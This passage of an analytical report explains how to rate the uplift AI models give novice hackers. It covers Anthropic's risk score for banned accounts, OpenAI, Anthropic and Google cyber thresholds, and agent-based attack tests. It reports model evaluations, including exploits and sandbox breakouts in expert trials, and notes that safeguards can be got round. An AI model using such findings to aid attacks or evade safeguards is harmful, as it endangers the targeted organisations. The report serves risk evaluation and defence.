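The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, similarly advises its members to plan for misuse by writing scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws he exploits, his techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. A rating also needs a success rate and a baseline.

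This is an invented example of a complete rating. A novice using model M on an ordinary subscription steals the customer database of a small company with an unpatched web server in 6 of 20 attempts, at $30 an attempt. Similar novices using a search engine and free tools succeed in 2 of 20.

| Part left out | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Model | The result holds for every chatbot, or still holds two versions later |
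| Access | Anyone can do this, when in fact the testers had switched the safeguards off |
| Person | A beginner managed it, when in fact the testers were professionals |
| Outcome | The attacker got the database, when "success" only meant logging in |
| Target | A bank is as exposed as the small company |
| How often | The attack always works, because one success in 20 is enough to say that a novice "can" do it |
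| Cost | A teenager could afford it, when each attempt cost $3,000 |
| Baseline | AI accounts for all six successes, when novices manage about two without it |

It is easy to overlook which version of a model people can access, because developers give similar names to versions with very different abilities. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because its safeguards detect hacking work and pass it to that weaker model. A novice with a Fable 5 subscription therefore gets much less help than one would expect from the Mythos 5 scores.

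Reporting "6 of 20" is better than "30%" because it shows how small the sample is. With 20 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The uplift of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 points, so this rating suggests that the model helped but doesn't establish it.

To compare the novice with a mid-level attacker, an evaluator has to fill in the form for both. If mid-level attackers succeed in 12 of 20 attempts without AI and 16 with it, the novice with model M is six successes behind mid-level attackers without AI and ten behind those with it. The gap was also ten when neither group had AI. A claim that novices have "caught up" should therefore specify whether the comparison group was using AI.

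### Anthropic's risk score

Organisations that have to sort through hundreds of cases often want a single number anyway. Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score shows what such a number can and cannot do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account gets up to 100 points in three parts:

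- Threat (35 points) covers how clearly the person meant harm, his technical skill, signals from threat intelligence and his efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm he asked for and how risky the interface was. Coding agents and direct programming access get the most points, because they can automate actions.
- Impact (30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

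Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) sought help with malware development and 54 (6.5%) with lateral movement, or spreading from machine to machine inside a network. Those 54 accounts averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to prepare, while the riskiest also use it once they are inside a network.

These are counts of what people asked for, so the 560 accounts are not 560 working pieces of malware. The small number for lateral movement also doesn't show that Claude was bad at it, because an attacker who never breaks into a network has no reason to ask for help moving through one.

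#### Does skill matter?

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore share about 8% of their variation (0.28 squared). Guru and colleagues infer that an attacker's skill is a poor predictor of how much uplift AI gives him.

That goes beyond the data, because the score includes no baseline. If a novice and an expert both had Claude write the same ransomware, they could get similar marks for the model's contribution and for potential impact, even though only the expert could have written it without Claude. The score would barely reflect this large difference in uplift.

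The skill grades may also be unreliable, since Claude assigned them from people's prompts and tool use. Noise weakens correlations, so if half the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28.

The number of techniques a person used was an equally weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The Chinese state-sponsored group that had Claude Code attack about thirty targets in 2025 scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. In Anthropic's analysis, the group stood out because its agent linked the stages into one operation. This is a good reason to test whole attacks instead of counting a model's skills.

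#### Why the score adds

The traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, because they want to notice dangerous people before all the components are in place.

An invented example with equal weights shows the difference. A criminal scores 80 for threat and 70 for vulnerability, because he has used a capable model to write malware. He scores 0 for impact, because nobody knows of a victim. Adding and averaging gives

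(80 + 70 + 0) / 3 = 50,

but multiplying gives

0.8 × 0.7 × 0 = 0.

A zero would put him at the bottom of the list, although Anthropic would want to stop him before he finds a victim. Multiplying would also hide a case that Guru and colleagues describe, in which an inexperienced user accidentally gets an agent to produce a self-spreading exploit. Anthropic would want to know about that exploit even though the user's intent scores zero.

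Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict success. Because it is a sum, a high mark in one place makes up for a zero elsewhere, but a real attack ends when one stage fails. With Anthropic's actual weights, the criminal in the example would get 28 + 24.5 + 0 = 52.5 points, which is above the average for the banned accounts even though he has not attacked anybody.

Multiplying would not turn the score into a forecast either. If his impact mark were 60, the product would be about 0.34, but this would not mean a 34% chance of success, because an impact mark of 60 isn't a probability. To test whether the score predicts success, Anthropic would have to check whether people with 60 points succeeded more often than people with 40, leaving out the impact marks because they already reflect what happened.

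#### Why the share of risky accounts rose

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they accept that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could in principle account for the whole rise in the riskier share. For example, 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier people might misuse Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 20% of both groups in the first half, it finds 200 low-risk and 100 riskier accounts, so 33% are riskier. If in the second half it catches 20% of the low-risk people but 50% of the riskier ones, it finds 200 low-risk and 250 riskier accounts, and the riskier share rises to 56% even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

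The choice of accounts could have a similar effect. Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts but analysed only those with enough detail to match to MITRE's catalogue of techniques. An attacker who lets an agent work inside a victim's network may well leave a fuller record than one who asks for a single script. If more people switched to agents during the year, more of the risky accounts would have qualified for the study.

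Part of the score measures the model, not the person. If Anthropic released stronger models during the year, the same request could have earned more points in the second half. Even a small increase could have moved many scores past the cut-off if they were already close to it. Assuming the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points for everybody would raise the share from 33% to 56%.

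There is some evidence of a real change. Between the two halves, requests for help with developing tools fell by 12%, while requests for help with finding user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%. Attackers may be using AI later in an attack than they used to, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting such work. Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by running the same detection tools and grader on random samples of users from both periods.

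### The laboratories' thresholds

AI companies also rate their own models against thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that every Forum member has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also says that such thresholds can be hard to set. The thresholds in three leading companies' frameworks have little in common.

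| Framework and threshold | Human level named for cyber | Whole attack required? | What the company took as crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None | No, it is one of two routes | GPT-5.6 Sol's results in OpenAI's cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | No, it is one of two routes | GPT-6 Astra's results on exploit tests and in expert-led trials |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable |
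| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | None | No | The framework names no model |

#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. To reach the Critical threshold, a model must either produce working exploits, without human help, for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

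OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to specifying who the model helps. The middle of its three cyber tiers repeats most of the wording for High but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations". A small organisation could be a criminal gang of competent programmers, so the tier is still not about novices.

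OpenAI sometimes rates a model High because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, even without direct evidence that it has. That rule is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but it makes the label weaker evidence of ability, and the label shouldn't be cited as proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, failed every time on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network. Those failures don't show that the rating was wrong, because the network may be harder than a "reasonably hardened" target, and Sol could also have qualified through its skill with software flaws alone.

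The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra began with the same rule. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, it had positive evidence. OpenAI had tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and the model found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

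All of that evidence concerns exploits. It supports the first route to Critical, although one browser and one operating system are fewer than the "many" systems in the definition. It doesn't show that Astra could carry out a whole attack. The best public evidence of that came three months later, when AISI reported that Astra had solved Zero Energy, though it started with some internal access and faced no security team.

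A novice would not have had the model that produced those benchmark results either, because OpenAI obtained them with the access it gives to approved defenders, not with Astra's default settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", and the word "Critical" leaves out that part of the rating form.

The thresholds may soon change. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it will revise its framework to reflect more capable models.

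#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. A separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote for California's law on frontier AI, sorts models into tiers for cyber offence. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their hacking ability mainly by comparing them with earlier models. For example, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test. Such comparisons show progress, but not what a person could do with the model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

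Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), a model crosses it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Because the threshold is about uplift, it at least has a baseline, which is a world without generative AI. A new Gemini model can therefore count as giving uplift even if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model. Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable.

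Google also sets an "alert threshold" below the main threshold, to warn it that a model may cross the main one before the next full assessment. A report that a model has reached an alert threshold therefore doesn't mean it has crossed the main one.

For biological weapons, all three companies specify a level of human skill or resources. OpenAI refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, Anthropic to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and Google to actors with low to medium resources. None of the cyber thresholds in the table specifies such a level. A likely reason is that OpenAI's highest threshold concerns what a model does without human help, so it doesn't matter who starts it.

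The thresholds also concern far greater harm than most criminals cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could turn a novice into a competent extortionist who collects $10,000 ransoms and still fall far short of that. A model could also be rated Critical in its developer's tests but give a novice little help if its safeguards work. The labels help identify which models deserve attention, but a comparison with human hackers has to come from the rating form.

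### Three ratings

The table fills in the form for a novice in three situations. "Measured" means someone tested the claim and reported the result, "inferred" means the claim follows from a measurement and an added assumption, and "unknown" means no published evidence settles it.

| Part | With a 2025 chatbot | With a 2026 agent, against an unpatched system | With the same agent, against a defended company |
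|---|---|---|---|
| Model and access | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others, with safeguards on (measured) | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, on sale to the public (measured) | The agent would agree to attack a live company (inferred from criminal cases) |
| Person | Volunteers whom RAND classed as novices (measured) | A novice would do as well as researchers who kept hacking knowledge out of their prompts (inferred) | Whether a novice could respond to a defender (unknown) |
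| Outcome | Finishing a practice attack (measured); getting money (unknown) | Solving practice challenges (measured); breaking into a real system (inferred); getting money (unknown) | Breaking in at least sometimes (inferred); leaving with data or money (unknown) |
| Target | Practice systems with no defenders (measured) | Practice systems (measured); real unpatched systems (inferred) | A company that watches its network (unknown) |
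| How often | 18 points more than without AI on the easiest attack, almost never on harder ones (measured) | Every challenge solved (measured); success rate per attempt (unknown) | Less often than with no defender (inferred); success rate (unknown) |
| Cost | Up to eight hours (measured); money (unknown) | Under an hour each and under $20 in total (measured) | More than with no defender (inferred); amount (unknown) |
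| Baseline | Similar novices without AI (measured) | People in the 2025 trial, who nearly all failed the harder attacks (inferred); novices with bought tools (unknown) | Unknown |

#### The 2025 chatbot

This rating has the most entries based on measurement, because Aguirre and colleagues compared real people with and without AI. It is also the least relevant to the present. Novices with a 2025 chatbot almost never finished a hard practice attack. They may have finished an easy one more often than novices without a chatbot, but most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

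#### The 2026 agent and the unpatched system

Turning the measurement into a rating requires assuming that novices can get the same results as researchers, and that results on practice systems carry over to real ones. The first assumption is fairly safe. Sperisen and colleagues point out that some people without technical skills may still find installing Claude Code daunting, but a chatbot can talk them through it. The second is also fairly safe when the real system has the same kind of publicly known flaw and nobody is monitoring it.

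The missing success rate matters less here than elsewhere, because the novice loses little when an attempt fails. He can probably break into some unpatched systems, though nobody has measured how many or whether he could make money from them.

The release of much stronger models since April 2026 doesn't automatically raise the rating. A novice who subscribes to Fable 5 and asks for an attack gets a response from Opus 4.8 at best, and safeguards may block the request. But Opus 4.8 is newer than the models RAND used, so the rating probably hasn't fallen either.

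The baseline is the weakest entry because the people who failed the harder attacks in 2025 did not have tools from a criminal market. The agent's uplift may be smaller when measured against a novice who rents such tools.

#### The defended company

Most entries in the last column are unknown, and arithmetic shows why it would be unwise to replace them with a guess. The novice succeeds only if the company has a weakness the agent can exploit, the agent does exploit it, and the defenders don't stop him in time. Someone pessimistic about the attacker's chances might put these probabilities at 10%, 50% and 10%, which gives

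0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

Someone more worried might choose 50%, 95% and 60%, which gives

0.50 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 29%.

None of these six numbers is absurd, yet one answer is 57 times the other. The chance that defenders fail to stop him accounts for a sixfold difference by itself, and it is the factor that existing tests measure least.

The results from criminal cases don't fill the gap, because the alleged South Korean ringleader was not a novice and the published accounts don't describe how well his victims defended themselves.

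Defenders also have AI. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests which include only the attacker leave out how much AI helps the defenders. A rating against a defended company should therefore describe the defenders' tools in as much detail as the attacker's, and give a date. If both sides improve at the same speed, the novice's success rate could stay flat for years while every test of his agent shows rapid progress.

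### When to make a new rating

The most obvious reason to redo a rating is the release of a new model, which can make even a careful rating out of date within months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

A rating can also go out of date while the model stays the same. OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better software around a model can get more out of it later. Other changes affect particular parts of the form:

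- Access changes when a developer releases a restricted model to the public, when a downloadable model of equal ability appears, or when somebody finds a reliable way round the safeguards. It also changes when safeguards improve, which can lower the rating.
- Cost changes when prices fall or when an agent needs fewer attempts.
- The baseline changes when criminals start to sell a better kit.
- The target changes when companies install a missing update or give their security teams better tools.
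- New evidence can replace an inferred entry with a measured one. A trial that gave novices an agent would do this for the second rating, even if no technology had changed.

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. Google runs a full assessment of a later version only if the model has gained meaningful new abilities that could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. An evaluator of AI-written malware could apply a similar rule by repeating a few cheap tests at the stages where novices usually get stuck. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on these bottlenecks because a little help there could quickly lead to more successful attacks. If a new model gets novices past a stage that used to stop them, the evaluator needs to test the whole attack again.

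Ratings should also have an expiry date, in case nobody notices a trigger. Anthropic plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. For hacking, three months seems right, because about that long passed between the end of RAND's human trial and the re-test that superseded it.
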